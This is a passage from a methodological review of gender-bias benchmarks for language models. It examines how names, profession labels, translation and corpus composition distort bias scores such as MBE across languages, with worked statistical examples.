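| Qwen 2.5 7B | −0.49 | +0.32 | +0.18 | +0.19 |
| Llama | −0.25 | −0.07 | +0.03 | −0.06 |
| Gemma 2 | −0.58 | +0.34 | +0.27 | −0.02 |
| Mistral 7B | −0.79 | +0.34 | +0.41 | +0.11 |

All five models favoured women's names, and gender had the largest effect in four of them. In Phi-3.5-mini, age and popularity had larger effects than gender. If the effects add up, this model would favour a woman's name from the 1980s over a man's name from the 2010s by 1.08. If the decades were swapped, it would favour the man's name by 0.21. Choosing male and female names from different generations could therefore reverse the apparent gender bias.

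Names may still be more dependable than some other cues. In *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) signalled a user's gender and race through a name, an explicit description or an earlier conversation. They asked three models, including GPT-5.2, for advice on health, pay and the law. In eight of the nine combinations of model and topic, at least two cues gave significant gender gaps in opposite directions. The gap measured with names was never in the opposite direction to the gap measured with most of the cues, although the majority isn't necessarily right.

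The study also found that different lists of names changed the models' answers in almost the same way, with correlations of about 0.99 in the race results. But the answers for Black and White names were just as strongly correlated. The agreement between lists may therefore reflect the effect of mentioning any name, and it does not show that every list would give the same gap.

### What to record about each name and profession

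Two names or professions with the same label can differ in many ways, so a test set should include the information its labels are based on. *Bias in the Tails* (2026) does part of this for 320 US first names. It cites the source of the names, gives men and women in each racial group the same surname, and describes its labels as signals associated with names rather than facts about people.

| What to record | For a name | For a profession |
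|---|---|---|
| Source of the label | Name list, country and years of birth | Statistics or survey, country and year |
| Strength of the association | Share of people with the name who are women | Share of workers who are women, and how strongly people associate the job with women |
| Other differences | Usual age, ethnicity and class; popularity; spelling and length | Status; how common the word is; whether its form states a gender |
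| The model's own association | Gender it infers, with "unknown" as an option | Gender it gives to a worker when none is stated |
| Role in the sentence | States the gender, or is the model's answer | Suggests a gender, or only provides context |

The birth years covered by a name list matter even when men's and women's names both come from that list. Hoffstedde and colleagues chose names given to children born in Japan between 2008 and 2022, but assigned them to applicants with adult careers. This mismatch affects men and women alike, so it needn't create a gender gap, but the results may not hold for names typical of older workers. The women's names were also shorter on average, which the researchers corrected for in their analysis.

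A term's gender label can depend on its exact wording as well as the profession it refers to. *ProText* lists "doctor" and "professor" as stereotypically male occupations but "Dr." and "Prof." as neutral titles. A tester who merged the two lists would have to choose which label to keep.

For each sentence, the test set should also record which word states the person's gender and how many other people the sentence names. The number of other people differed between the masculine and feminine halves of GAP. With this information, a tester can report results for names and professions separately and check whether a combined score depends on the share of each. Tonneau and colleagues also recommend reporting a separate result for each cue and the range across cues, instead of one pooled figure.

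## Whether the same shares can be kept across languages

Even an accurate translation can upset the balance of a test set that is balanced in English. Languages differ in which words mark a person's gender, so translation can add or remove gendered words. A profession's stereotype label can also be wrong in a country where the share of men and women in that job is different.

Murillo, Perez-de-Viñaspre and Perez (2026) give a clear example of added gender in *Gender Bias in MT for a Genderless Language*. They searched FLORES+, a set of 1,012 English sentences that translators have put into about 200 languages, for sentences that refer to someone of a stated gender. The smaller counts below are calculated from the paper's percentages.

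| | English | Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences with a gendered reference | 155 | 363 |
| Of these, sentences with a proper name | 77 (50%) | 71 (20%) |
| Of these, sentences with a masculine form used in a general sense | Not applicable | 218 (60%) |

The number of sentences with names barely changes from English to Spanish, but their share of gendered sentences falls from half to a fifth because many other words are gendered in Spanish. Masculine plurals such as "los investigadores" ("the researchers"), which can also refer to mixed groups, are common enough to account for the whole increase in gendered sentences. A bias score averaged over all gendered sentences would therefore give names much less weight in Spanish than in English.

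### Languages that inflect the profession

The English word "programmer" can refer to a man or a woman, but Italian has the masculine "programmatore" and the feminine "programmatrice". *Detecting Bias and Intersectional Bias in Italian Word Embeddings and Language Models* (Puttick and Kurpicz-Briki, 2025) gives the pair "Lui è un programmatore" and "Lei è una programmatrice". The English translations differ only in the pronoun, but the Italian sentences also differ in the article and the profession, so a model may score the masculine sentence higher only because "programmatrice" is a rarer word.

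Kononykhina, Haensch and Kreuter (*Proceedings of the 6th Workshop on Gender Bias in Natural Language Processing*, 2025) report on models that match German job titles to official occupation codes. The masculine and feminine forms of the same title, such as "Autor" and "Autorin", produced different top-five lists of suggestions in 54% to 82% of cases, depending on the model.

Inflection also forces the translator to specify genders that the English sentence leaves open. In "The doctor asked the nurse to help her", only the doctor's gender is stated, but a Spanish translator must choose one for the nurse too. If the translator always picks the more common "la enfermera", every sentence about a nurse gains a stereotypically feminine word that a count of pronouns would miss. The Spanish sentence also begins with "la doctora", which gives the doctor's gender before the model reaches the pronoun.

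### Languages that drop pronouns or lack gendered ones

Basque has no grammatical gender, and its pronouns don't distinguish men from women. When Murillo and colleagues translated WinoMT into Basque, the "he" and "she" versions of a sentence became identical. Removing the duplicates left 1,827 of the original 3,888 sentences. The Basque set has no masculine or feminine sentences, and so no stereotypical or anti-stereotypical ones, which means the gender gap (ΔG) and the stereotype gap (ΔS) can't be calculated. Instead, they had models translate the sentences into Spanish and French and recorded which gender the models gave each worker.

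Gendered pronouns can also disappear from languages that have them. Danish, Swedish and Russian use a separate, genderless possessive when something belongs to the subject of the sentence. In Danish, an engineer who picks up "her" own glasses picks up "sine" glasses, and so does one who picks up "his". González, Barrett and colleagues (2020), in *Type B Reflexivization as an Unambiguous Testbed for Multilingual Multi-Task Gender Bias*, gave translation systems English sentences with "his" and "her" and counted how often the output used the genderless form:

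| Target language | Sentences with "his" | Sentences with "her" |
|---|---|---|
| Danish | 93.7% | 72.9% |
| Swedish | 90.0% | 73.1% |
| Russian | 69.3% | 18.1% |

The systems dropped the masculine pronoun more often, so machine translation could unbalance a test set. Suppose a tester translated 100 sentences with "his" and 100 with "her" into Russian this way. If all the remaining translations kept a gendered pronoun, about 31 would be masculine and 82 feminine, making the balanced set 73% feminine. The sentences that kept their pronouns would also change meaning, because a gendered possessive in Russian implies that the object belongs to someone else. These systems date from 2020 or earlier. Newer ones may handle the possessives differently, which a tester can easily check by repeating the count.

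### Professions whose workers differ between countries

Translating a test set can make its stereotype labels wrong even if all the gendered words are kept. González and colleagues used official US figures in which women made up 5.7% of painters, and Russian figures, mostly from the Federal State Statistics Service, in which women made up 57%. By the usual cutoff of half, "painter" is a stereotypically male profession in the United States and a stereotypically female one in Russia, so "She is a painter" would change from an anti-stereotypical sentence to a stereotypical one when translated into Russian.

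One wrong label has a small effect. Suppose a test has 40 equally common professions, and a model picks the sentence that fits the local stereotype in 80% of pairs about painters. If painters were labeled with the wrong gender, the tester would record 20% instead, which would lower the total score by 60 / 40, or 1.5 points. Ten such errors would lower it by 15 points.

Errors on that scale seem unlikely for the four countries whose languages González and colleagues tested, because employment figures there correlate strongly with American ones. Still, national figures fit the models' errors slightly better in several cases. For translation into Swedish, the correlation between the percentage of women in a profession and the extra errors on sentences with "her" was −0.31 with Swedish figures and −0.14 with US ones. For Russian, it was −0.31 with Russian figures and −0.20 with US ones. These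 comparisons cover at most 51 professions, so the differences could be due to chance.

Matching job titles across countries also introduces errors. González and colleagues report that women make up 97.5% of pathologists in the United States and 60% in Denmark. The American figure is probably for speech-language pathologists, who treat speech disorders and are overwhelmingly women, rather than for doctors who examine tissue samples.

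Local workforce figures solve the labelling problem but make the score specific to the country they come from. Murillo and colleagues used July 2025 data from Lanbide, the Basque public employment service. One of their scores divides the share of masculine translations by the share of men in the profession and subtracts 1, so 0 means the translations match the workforce. The last column below is calculated from their published figures for Spanish.

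| Profession | Men in the Basque workforce | Score | Implied share of masculine translations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Housekeeper | 3.5% | 23.4 | 85% |
| Tailor | 7.3% | 12.4 | 98% |

The models translated "tailor" as masculine more often than "housekeeper", but "tailor" gets about half the bias score because the share of men is twice as large among tailors as among housekeepers. In a country where 7% of housekeepers were men, the same translations of "housekeeper" would score about 11 instead of 23. A tester who wants to compare countries therefore needs the share of masculine translations as well as the score.

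The overall bias towards men doesn't depend on this choice of score. All 15 systems that Murillo and colleagues tested, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, favoured masculine forms. In Spanish, the correlation between the systems' choices and the Basque workforce ranged from 0.07 to 0.49 and was highest for GPT-5.

### Counting gendered words in 55 languages

Muller, Alastruey and colleagues (2023), in *The GENDER-GAP Pipeline*, counted gendered words in many more languages. They started with about ten English nouns for men, ten for women and ten for people of unspecified gender, such as "father", "woman" and "person". Native speakers translated the list into 54 other languages and added inflected forms. A program then searches a text for the listed words and divides the number of matches by the total number of words.

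They ran the program on the test portion of FLORES, an earlier release of the FLORES+ sentences. The last column, which divides the masculine figure by the feminine one, is not in the original.

| | Feminine words | Masculine words | Masculine words per feminine word |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.121% | 0.065% | 0.5 |
| Average across languages | 0.128% | 0.144% | 1.1 |
| Belarusian | 0.161% | 0.434% | 2.7 |

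The English version has almost twice as many feminine words as masculine ones, while the Belarusian translation of the same sentences has nearly three times as many masculine words as feminine ones. However, the counts are small. Among the 23,211 words of the English text, the program found about 28 feminine words and 15 masculine ones, a difference that a couple of articles about women could explain. In the Belarusian text, it found about 34 feminine words and 92 masculine ones, which is harder to attribute to chance.

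The program also ran on NTREX, a set of 1,997 English news sentences with translations. Muller and colleagues report that 30 of the 45 languages they examined lean masculine, including Arabic, which has about 55 masculine words and 54 feminine ones. They meant to count only gaps larger than two standard errors, but they seem to have compared gaps in percent with standard errors in fractions, which makes almost any gap pass. If each gendered word is treated as an independent observation, fewer than 20 of the 45 languages have a masculine surplus that clearly exceeds chance. These include Spanish, French, Italian, Czech and Belarusian.

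Several things can change the counts in translation:

- A translator may add a gendered word. An English news sentence about a shark that injures a "13-year-old" became a sentence about a "niño" (boy) in Spanish.
- The target language may have no neutral word. Lithuanian has no single word for "siblings", so the translation is "brothers and sisters", which adds one word to each count.
- A masculine word may have a general meaning. Spanish "padres" can mean "fathers" or "parents".
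- The program may misread a word. Vietnamese "ba" means both "father" and "three", so some numbers count as men.

Translators can also leave out a gendered word, a loss that researchers have measured in TED talks and news.

Muller and colleagues warn against comparing the percentages across languages, because the word lists aren't fully parallel and some languages need more words than others to express the same thing. Dividing the number of masculine words by the number of feminine ones corrects for the difference in length, since the total word count cancels out, but it doesn't correct for the differences between the word lists.

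The list is also limited to family terms and general words for people. It has no professions, first names or pronouns, and only about 10% of sentences contain a word on it. The results therefore show that translation can change the balance of gendered words in a text, but not how much it would change the balance in a test built around professions such as nurse and carpenter.

### How EuroGEST handles differences between languages

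EuroGEST starts from 3,565 English sentences that illustrate 16 stereotypes, seven about women and nine about men. The sentences are in the first person, such as "I am emotional", and don't indicate the speaker's gender in English. Many other languages require such sentences to mark it. In Slovak, for example, a man says "Som emotívny" and a woman says "Som emotívna".

Rowe and colleagues used Google Translate to produce versions in 29 other European languages. For the 20 languages that can mark gender in such sentences, they first placed each sentence in a frame, "The man said" or "The woman said", so that the program would produce a masculine and a feminine translation. They then removed the frame and compared the two:

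- If the translations were identical, they kept the sentence as neutral.
- If the translations differed by up to two letters in one word, they kept both as a matched pair.
- If the translations differed more than that, they discarded them.

The researchers also discarded translations whose quality, as estimated by a second program, was too low. A neutral sentence has to go back into a frame, such as "he said" or "she said", before it can test for gender bias. Seven of the languages have no gendered pronouns or don't use them in this position, so their frames use "the man" and "the woman" instead. Professional translators checked 100 sentences per language and agreed with the gender labels in 95.9% of cases.

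This method keeps masculine and feminine sentences equally common in every language, because each sentence has one version of each. It doesn't keep the balance between stereotypes. These are the numbers of sentences in English and in Maltese, which lost the most:

| Stereotype | English | Maltese |
|---|---|---|
| Women are neat | 207 | 27 |
| Women are beautiful | 243 | 43 |
| Men are professional | 215 | 102 |
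| Men are leaders | 222 | 103 |
| All stereotypes about women | 1,572 (44%) | 405 (36%) |
| All stereotypes about men | 1,993 (56%) | 716 (64%) |

Suppose a model prefers the masculine version of every kind of sentence 80% of the time. It then prefers the stereotypical version in 80% of the sentences with stereotypes about men and 20% of those with stereotypes about women. A preference score over all sentences would be 53.5 in English and 58.3 in Maltese, so the model would look more stereotyped in Maltese only because of which sentences the filters removed. Rowe and colleagues avoid this by averaging within each stereotype first. Maltese is an extreme case, partly because the quality program doesn't support it. The share of stereotypes about women stayed at 44% in Italian and fell to 40% in Ukrainian.

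Averaging each stereotype separately can't correct for which of its sentences remain. The two-letter rule removes many sentences from Slavic languages, where several words in a sentence may show the speaker's gender. It also lets in some faulty pairs. In Portuguese, "I asked the artist on a date" became a pair because Google Translate made the artist a woman when the speaker was a man, and a man when the speaker was a woman. The word that differs therefore shows the artist's gender instead of the speaker's.

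Languages also mark gender in different ways. Every English test sentence needs a frame with "he" or "she", while many Slovak sentences show gender in a word ending. A model may respond differently to "he said" than to an adjective ending, so a difference between English and Slovak scores may not reflect a difference in stereotypes.

Rowe and colleagues tested 24 models from six families, including Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5, and found 13 of the 16 stereotypes consistently across languages. The strongest were that women are beautiful, empathetic and neat, and that men are leaders, strong, tough and professional. The other three, that women are weak and that men are providers and sexual, were weak or reversed. Larger models generally had stronger stereotypes, and training to follow instructions didn't reliably reduce them.

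The ranking of stereotypes within each language is the best-supported of these results, because it doesn't require Maltese and English scores to be on the same scale. There were exceptions in individual languages, such as Czech, where the models associated childishness more with women although the set labels it a stereotype about men. This may be a real difference between languages or a result of which sentences were kept, and the 91 remaining Czech sentences on childishness aren't enough to tell which.

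### Sets adapted by hand

Adapting test sentences by hand can preserve the gender cue by moving it to another word. Hindi uses the same pronoun for "he" and "she", but its verbs and adjectives can show gender. For *Gender Inflected or Bias Inflicted*, Singh (2023) wrote 704 Hindi sentences modelled on WinoBias, each with two professions. If the pronoun refers to the first person mentioned, a verb ending shows that person's gender. If it refers to the second, an adjective or a postposition (a word like a preposition that follows its noun) does so. Singh then had four systems translate the sentences into English and checked whether they chose "he" or "she" correctly.

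| System | Accuracy | ΔG | ΔS |
|---|---|---|---|
| IndicTrans | 48.9% | 48.5 | −0.1 |
| AWS Translate | 49.9% | 51.9 | −0.2 |
| Microsoft Translator | 57.7% | 32.9 | 0.2 |
| Google Translate | 69.0% | 10.6 | −3.8 |

All four stereotype gaps are close to zero. Singh suggests that the systems may have used "he" for nearly everyone, or that the labels may be wrong for India, because Singh couldn't obtain suitable Indian figures and kept the US ones.

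The first explanation fits IndicTrans and AWS Translate well, since their results resemble those of the always-masculine system. It fits Google Translate less well, because it got the gender right for many more women. Wrong labels could have hidden a stereotype gap there, just as misread names shrink a gender gap. If a quarter of the labels were wrong and the stereotypes were equally strong for all professions, a 10-point gap would appear as 5 points. But the professions may also have had little effect on Google Translate's choice of gender, and the test can't distinguish the two cases without Indian labels.

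Puttick and Kurpicz-Briki went further and changed the content to suit Italy. They started from the French version of CrowS-Pairs because they assumed that Italian stereotypes would be closer to French ones than to American ones. The French researchers had already removed pairs that made no sense in France and, as *Dutch CrowS-Pairs* (2025) notes, added new ones. Four Italian colleagues then removed or adapted whatever didn't fit Italy. The Italian version has 306 pairs about gender, compared with 262 in the English original.

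An Italian BERT model scored 53.27 on the gender pairs, compared with 58.0 for English BERT in the original English study. Puttick and Kurpicz-Briki suggest that the adapted set may lack many common Italian stereotypes, which would lower the score. The Italian model may also be less biased, or the difference may be noise, since each score has a margin of error of about 6 points. The two scores aren't enough to tell which explanation is right, because the model, language and set of pairs all differ.

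Translating a test can require manual work even when the content stays the same. GG-BBQ is a German version of an English question-answering test. Its developers found that an expert had to correct the machine translations because of German grammatical gender. They also put sentences with group terms and sentences with first names in separate subsets, so a tester can see whether changing the share of names would affect the results.

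### Translating one set or writing a new one for each language

In *Measuring Normative and Descriptive Biases in Language Models Using Census Data*, Touileb, Øvrelid and Velldal (2023) built separate tests for four countries instead of translating one. They took the occupations from each country's official statistics: 235 for France, 314 for the United States, 2,415 for Norway and 3,325 for the United Kingdom. Speakers of the languages wrote the masculine and feminine forms by hand. The labels therefore suit each country, but the lists differ greatly in length and detail.

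One of their scores is the percentage of occupations that a model correctly classifies as female, male or balanced. An occupation counts as female or male if more than 55% of its workers are of that gender, and as balanced otherwise. RoBERTa-large, an English model, scored 34.56% on the British list and 42.81% on the American one. On both lists, all its correct answers were female occupations, apparently because it associated almost every occupation with women. Its score is therefore the percentage of female occupations on the list. The 8-point difference comes from the lists, although it makes the model seem to reflect American employment better than British employment.

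Models with similar total scores can also make opposite errors. BARThez, a French model, scored 37.08% on the French list, close to RoBERTa-large's British result, but all its correct answers were for male occupations. Touileb and colleagues acknowledge that different lists make it hard to rank models across languages, and recommend comparing models within a country.

| | Translating one set | Writing a set for each language |
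|---|---|---|
| Stays the same | The stereotypes and, before any filtering, the number of sentences about each | The procedure for choosing and labelling professions |
| Can change | The number and type of gendered words, and whether the labels are right | The professions, the size of the list and the share of professions that women dominate |
| Hard to compare | Bias levels in languages that state gender differently | Total scores in countries with different lists |

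Translation is better for testing one stereotype across languages, such as whether a model associates leadership with men in both Polish and Portuguese. New sets are better for finding stereotypes that matter locally, since translation can't add a stereotype that the original lacks. Neither approach removes the effect of grammar. *Estimating Grammatical Gender Directions in Contextual Embeddings under Controlled and Natural Contexts* (2026) criticises multilingual tests in general for mixing grammatical gender with social gender. A locally written Italian sentence about a "programmatrice" has this problem as much as a translated one.

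Translated and adapted sets remain in use. *Social Bias Neurons in Multilingual Language Models* (2026), for example, uses multilingual versions of CrowS-Pairs to find the parts of a model that contribute to bias. If a set combines translated and local pairs, as the French version does, labeling each pair's origin would let a tester compare languages using the translated pairs and report the local ones separately.

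## What happened when several languages were scored from the same corpora

TED talks and international news stories are already available in many languages, so a tester can use them instead of translating a test set or writing a new one. *Gender Bias in Masked Language Models for Multiple Languages* took this approach in eight languages with the Multilingual Bias Evaluation (MBE) score. Two years later, Yu and colleagues recalculated the score for four of those languages, starting from more than five times as many TED sentences. The models for all four languages had seemed to favour men in the earlier study, but seemed to favour women in the new one.

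### How the score works

The MBE score requires no labelled sentences in the target language. Kaneko and colleagues calculate it in four steps:

1. A program searches the English sentences for gendered words, such as "father" and "she", and for the men's and women's names in CrowS-Pairs. It skips any sentence that contains words for both genders.
2. The program takes the translation of each sentence it found and gives it the same gender label. It discards sentences from the larger group until there are equal numbers of masculine and feminine ones.
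3. A masked language model for the target language scores every translation.
4. The program compares every masculine sentence with every feminine one and records how often the masculine sentence scores higher. Comparisons between similar sentences count for more.

The score of a sentence T with n words is

A(T) = (1/n) × Σ αᵢ log P(wᵢ | T)

where αᵢ is the average attention that the model gives to word i, a measure of how much it uses that word when it processes the sentence. Unlike the pseudo-log-likelihood described earlier, this score leaves each word visible while the model estimates its probability.

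The bias score combines all the comparisons:

MBE = 100 × Σ C(m, f) × I(m, f) / Σ C(m, f)

Both sums run over every combination of a masculine sentence m and a feminine sentence f. I(m, f) is 1 if A(m) is greater than A(f), and 0 otherwise. C(m, f) is the cosine similarity between the model's numerical representations of the two sentences.

By this formula, a score above 50 means the model tends to prefer masculine sentences. One passage in the paper has this reversed, which conflicts with the formula and the paper's validation experiments.

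The sentences in a comparison can differ in much more than gender. The paper's own example compares "He is a baseball player" with "She is a nurse". Suppose a model ignores gender and gives higher scores to sentences on familiar topics. If 60% of the masculine sentences and 50% of the feminine ones are on familiar topics, and sentences on equally familiar topics each win half the time, then

score = 50 + (60 − 50) / 2 = 55

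The similarity weights correct this only slightly. If C is 0.9 for two equally familiar topics and 0.6 otherwise, the score falls to 54. That is still higher than four of the eight TED scores in the paper, even though this model has no gender bias.

Kaneko and colleagues validated the score on the gender sentences of CrowS-Pairs. They split the matched pairs into a masculine group and a feminine group, compared every sentence in one with every sentence in the other, and checked the result against the usual pair-by-pair score. Across 11 English models, the two scores had a correlation of 0.63 and fell on the same side of 50 in 72% of cases. This agreement is moderate, and the conditions were favourable because the two groups came from matched pairs and so covered the same topics. In TED talks, the sentences that mention men and those that mention women differ in topic.

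The same check on four Japanese models gave scores that differed from the pair-by-pair scores by 1 to 5 points, and one model's score crossed 50. Most of the biases that the paper reports for TED and news are no larger than these differences.

### Talks compared with news

Kaneko and colleagues scored each language's model on TED talks and on news from Global Voices:

| Language | TED | News |
|---|---|---|
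| Arabic | 55.72 | 54.39 |
| German | 54.69 | 55.12 |
| Russian | 54.59 | 51.00 |
| Japanese | 54.52 | 50.99 |
| Portuguese | 53.07 | 54.99 |
| Chinese | 52.86 | 51.80 |
| Indonesian | 52.38 | 50.52 |
| Spanish | 51.44 | 51.69 |

Each row shows the same model in every column, so only the sentences differ. Russian ranks third on TED and sixth on news, while Portuguese moves from fifth to second. Someone who read only the news column would conclude that the Japanese and Russian models were almost neutral.

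Some of these differences could be due to chance. The Japanese news score comes from roughly 810,000 comparisons, but these reuse the same 1,800 or so sentences, so they aren't independent. If all comparisons count equally, a score near 50 has a margin of error of about 82/√n points, where n is the number of sentences for each gender. For Indonesian news, with about 500 sentences in total, the margin is 5 points, so that score is too imprecise to support much of a conclusion. The Japanese margins are about 1.5 points on TED and 2.7 on news, and the Russian margins are smaller. The drops of about 3.5 points in these two languages are therefore probably real, although the true margins are wider because sentences from the same talk resemble each other.

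Translation may also have removed the gender from some sentences. When Kaneko and colleagues checked news sentences with "he" or "she", they found the corresponding pronoun in more than 80% of the German, Portuguese and Russian translations but in only about 60% of the Japanese ones. Japanese speakers often omit the subject, so "He owns a grocery store" can become "Owns a grocery store". If 60% of all Japanese sentences kept their gender, both sentences would be gendered in only 36% of comparisons. This might explain why the Japanese news score is close to 50, but it can't explain the Russian score.

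Kaneko and colleagues point out that the remaining words may still suggest a gender, and that masculine and feminine sentences lost their pronouns about equally often. But the score of a sentence without its pronoun reflects only the topics speakers discuss when they mention men or women.

### Using all the TED sentences

Yu and colleagues estimate that the earlier study used about a quarter of the available TED sentences. They repeated the procedure with all the sentences, drawing the balanced set five times. The table shows the average score and standard deviation across the five draws. The newer sentence counts were taken before balancing.

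| Language | 2022 sentences | 2022 score | 2024 sentences | 2024 score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 6,800 | 52.86 | 36,270 | 46.67 ± 0.55 |
| German | 4,700 | 54.69 | 26,639 | 45.78 ± 1.72 |
| Portuguese | 5,700 | 53.07 | 29,975 | 46.70 ± 0.81 |
| Spanish | 7,100 | 51.44 | 37,808 | 48.52 ± 1.04 |

English, which the earlier study had not scored on TED, got 52.07.

Yu and colleagues attribute the reversals to the smaller samples in the earlier study, but sample size alone is unlikely to explain them. A random sample of 4,700 German sentences would have a margin of error of about 1.7 points, and the German score fell by 8.9 points. Chance would also push some scores up and others down, but all four fell.

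The earlier sentences may not have been a random part of the collection. The two programs may also have calculated different scores, because the formula that Yu and colleagues give for A(T) hides each word while the model predicts it. A tester could draw many samples of 4,700 sentences from the full German set and score them with a single program. If nearly all the scores were close to 46, the size of the earlier sample would not be the cause.

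*Multiple-Debias* (Liang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) still uses the MBE score to judge methods for reducing bias in German, Spanish, Chinese and Japanese. It reports scores as distances from 50, which hides reversals like the ones above. On that scale, the two German scores become 4.69 and 4.22 and look nearly the same.

### A word list for each language

Yu and colleagues searched each language directly to avoid assuming that translations preserve gender. They translated an English list of gendered words with three online translators, and native speakers removed unnatural or ambiguous entries.

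To test the lists, Yu and colleagues took 11,000 random English sentences from TED, selected those with a gendered word, and checked whether the translations contained a word from the target language's list. The share that did was 91.7% in German, 81.5% in Spanish, 76.9% in Portuguese and 75.2% in Chinese. The share was much lower in Indonesian (46.5%), Russian (45.2%), Japanese (36.6%) and Arabic (19.0%), so they left those four languages out.

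Coverage can be low either because the translation has no gendered word, as often happens in Indonesian and Japanese, or because it uses an inflected form that isn't on the word list. Missing forms probably explain much of the low coverage in Russian, where more than 80% of the news translations had kept their pronouns. Arabic had the highest TED score in the 2022 study, but a gender could be confirmed with the word list in fewer than a fifth of its translations.

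The word lists leave out first names because of the transliteration problem described above. In the earlier study, replacing transliterated names with local ones changed scores by at most 2.29 points, so leaving names out may mainly affect which sentences enter the test. In English, the MBE method finds 39,040 gendered sentences and the word list finds 34,970.

Because each language is searched separately, the test sentences are also no longer translations of one another. The Spanish word list matched 114,168 gendered sentences, more than three times as many as the English list. The share of masculine sentences is about 14 percentage points higher in English than in German. The talks are largely the same, so most of that difference must come from the translations and the word lists.

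### Two ways of making matched pairs

Yu and colleagues also proposed a strict bias metric that compares only matched pairs of sentences, instead of comparing every masculine sentence with every feminine one. It gives the percentage of pairs in which the masculine version scores higher. They made the pairs in two ways.

The word-list method swaps the gendered word for its counterpart, as with "waitress" and "waiter". In German, about a fifth of the sentences also needed a different article or adjective, so "ein guter Mann" (a good man) became "eine gute Frau" (a good woman). To keep the contexts balanced, the researchers used equal numbers of originally masculine and originally feminine sentences.

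The other method hides the gendered word and looks for masculine and feminine words with a probability of at least 1% among the model's ten most likely predictions. If it finds a word for only one gender, it takes the other from the list. If it finds neither, it drops the sentence.

The direct comparison metric is the percentage of sentences in which the model's top masculine word is more probable than its top feminine word. It does not use the sentence scores.

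| Language | Word-list pairs | Model-chosen pairs | Direct comparison | Masculine share of sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 50.39 | 45.49 | 75.18 | 62.83% |
| Chinese | 46.42 | 53.15 | 89.62 | 63.67% |
| German | 52.31 | 55.43 | 44.72 | 48.92% |
| Portuguese | 51.77 | 61.04 | 73.36 | 65.89% |
| Spanish | 41.68 | 50.74 | 72.34 | 66.29% |

The two kinds of matched pairs give opposite directions of bias in English, Chinese and Spanish. The difference is clearest in Chinese, where the scores fall on opposite sides of 50, each more than 3 points away. In English and Spanish, one score indicates that the model favours women, while the other (word-list in English, model-chosen in Spanish) is close to neutral.

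The choice of words is a likely reason for the differences. A text may contain "waitress" where a model would fill the gap with "she", and the model's preference between "he" and "she" can differ from its preference between "waiter" and "waitress". In Chinese, the model filled more than 18,000 sentences with only 12 masculine and 4 feminine words. Two models tested in this way would also have different test sets, even in the same language, because sentences are dropped when the model has no confident gendered prediction for them. This removed 26% of the Chinese sentences and 10.5% of the German ones.

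Matching also works less well in some languages. The two versions of a sentence can become identical, as in the earlier Basque example. *Social Bias in Multilingual Language Models* (2025) notes that in heavily gendered languages, the two versions can differ in almost every word.

### When the score follows the corpus

The direct comparison score is above 50 in the four languages where most sentences are masculine, and below 50 in German, where slightly fewer than half are. Yu and colleagues conclude that the score is unreliable for measuring a model's bias on an uneven corpus, though it can describe the corpus.

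A model can often work out the hidden word's gender from the rest of the sentence. In Spanish, for instance, hiding "camarera" (waitress) leaves the feminine article "la" in place. Suppose a model recovers the original gender in a share r of sentences, for men and women alike, and the corpus has a masculine share of m. Then

score = m × r + (1 − m) × (1 − r)

A model that always recovers the gender gets a score equal to the masculine share, so even with no gender preference it would score 62.83 on the English sentences and 48.92 on the German ones.

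But the corpus can't explain the whole score. In English, the model chose a masculine word in 75.18% of cases. Even if it did so in every originally masculine sentence, it must also have done so in at least a third of the originally feminine ones, assuming that the dropped sentences didn't change the shares. In Chinese, the same calculation gives at least 71% of the feminine sentences. These models seem to favour masculine words, but the single score mixes this preference with the makeup of the corpus. Averaging separate scores for the originally masculine and originally feminine sentences would give 50 for any value of r in the formula, so any difference from 50 would come from the model.

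The evidence also links the corpus only to the direction of the score, not to its size. Among the four languages with a masculine majority, Spanish has the highest masculine share but the lowest score, so the pattern depends mainly on German.

### Why equal counts can still give an unstable score

Both studies discarded part of the larger group to get equal numbers of masculine and feminine sentences. The MBE procedure discarded about a third of the sentences in every language that Yu and colleagues tested. Random discarding equalizes the number of sentences but not their topics, wording or length.

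Suppose a collection has 200 masculine sentences, 40 of them on familiar topics, and 100 feminine ones. A tester who keeps 100 masculine sentences at random would expect 20 on familiar topics, but could easily get from 14 to 26. For the model that ignores gender and prefers familiar topics, the MBE score would vary by about 3 points in either direction, even though every sample has 100 sentences for each gender.

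With 20,000 masculine sentences and 10,000 feminine ones, the same variation would be only about 0.3 points. A larger collection therefore makes the score more repeatable, but doesn't remove a consistent difference in topics. If men appear more often in sentences on familiar topics, randomly discarding sentences won't change that.

Random discarding also seems too weak to explain the variation that Yu and colleagues reported. The German word-list method discards only 2.17% of the sentences, so its five draws are nearly identical and their scores should have a standard deviation of about 0.04 points, but the reported figure is 0.64. Five runs that each used a fifth of the pairs would produce about that much variation. Yu and colleagues call the runs "folds", which often means separate parts of a dataset, but they also describe keeping the whole smaller group each time. If the runs did use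 fifths, the published deviations overstate how much a score from the full collection would vary.

### Separating languages from samples

Neither study can show that language itself makes one model more biased than another. Each language had its own model, trained on its own data, so a difference in measured bias between German and Spanish could come from the models even if the sentences were perfectly matched.

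To isolate the effect of language, a tester needs the same model and the same sentences in each language. The tester can then subtract each item's English score from its score in the other language and average the differences. Resampling the items many times, while keeping each translation with its original, shows how much the average depends on the choice of items. Rewording the English items and scoring them again also shows how much wording alone changes the score. *Tracing Stereotypes from Representation to Output in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) describes a set of parallel items in English, Spanish, Dutch and Turkish, and Rowe and colleagues scored the same models across 30 languages.

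Kumar comes closest to meeting all these conditions. The study tested ten models on 362 English items and their translations into seven languages, and also reworded the English items, mostly by translating them into another language and back. On a scale from 0 to 1, stereotype scores in Hindi, Swahili and Korean fell by 0.025 to 0.029 more than rewording could explain. The results for Arabic, Chinese and French were borderline, and Spanish showed no clear difference.

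Small differences require a lot of items. Kumar found that the change in an item's score after translation had a standard deviation of 0.21. For an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 0.02 in one model, a tester needs roughly

n = (2.8 × 0.21 / 0.02)² ≈ 860 items

which agrees with Kumar's own estimate of about 850. Many gender tests are smaller than this. CrowS-Pairs, for instance, has 262 gender pairs.

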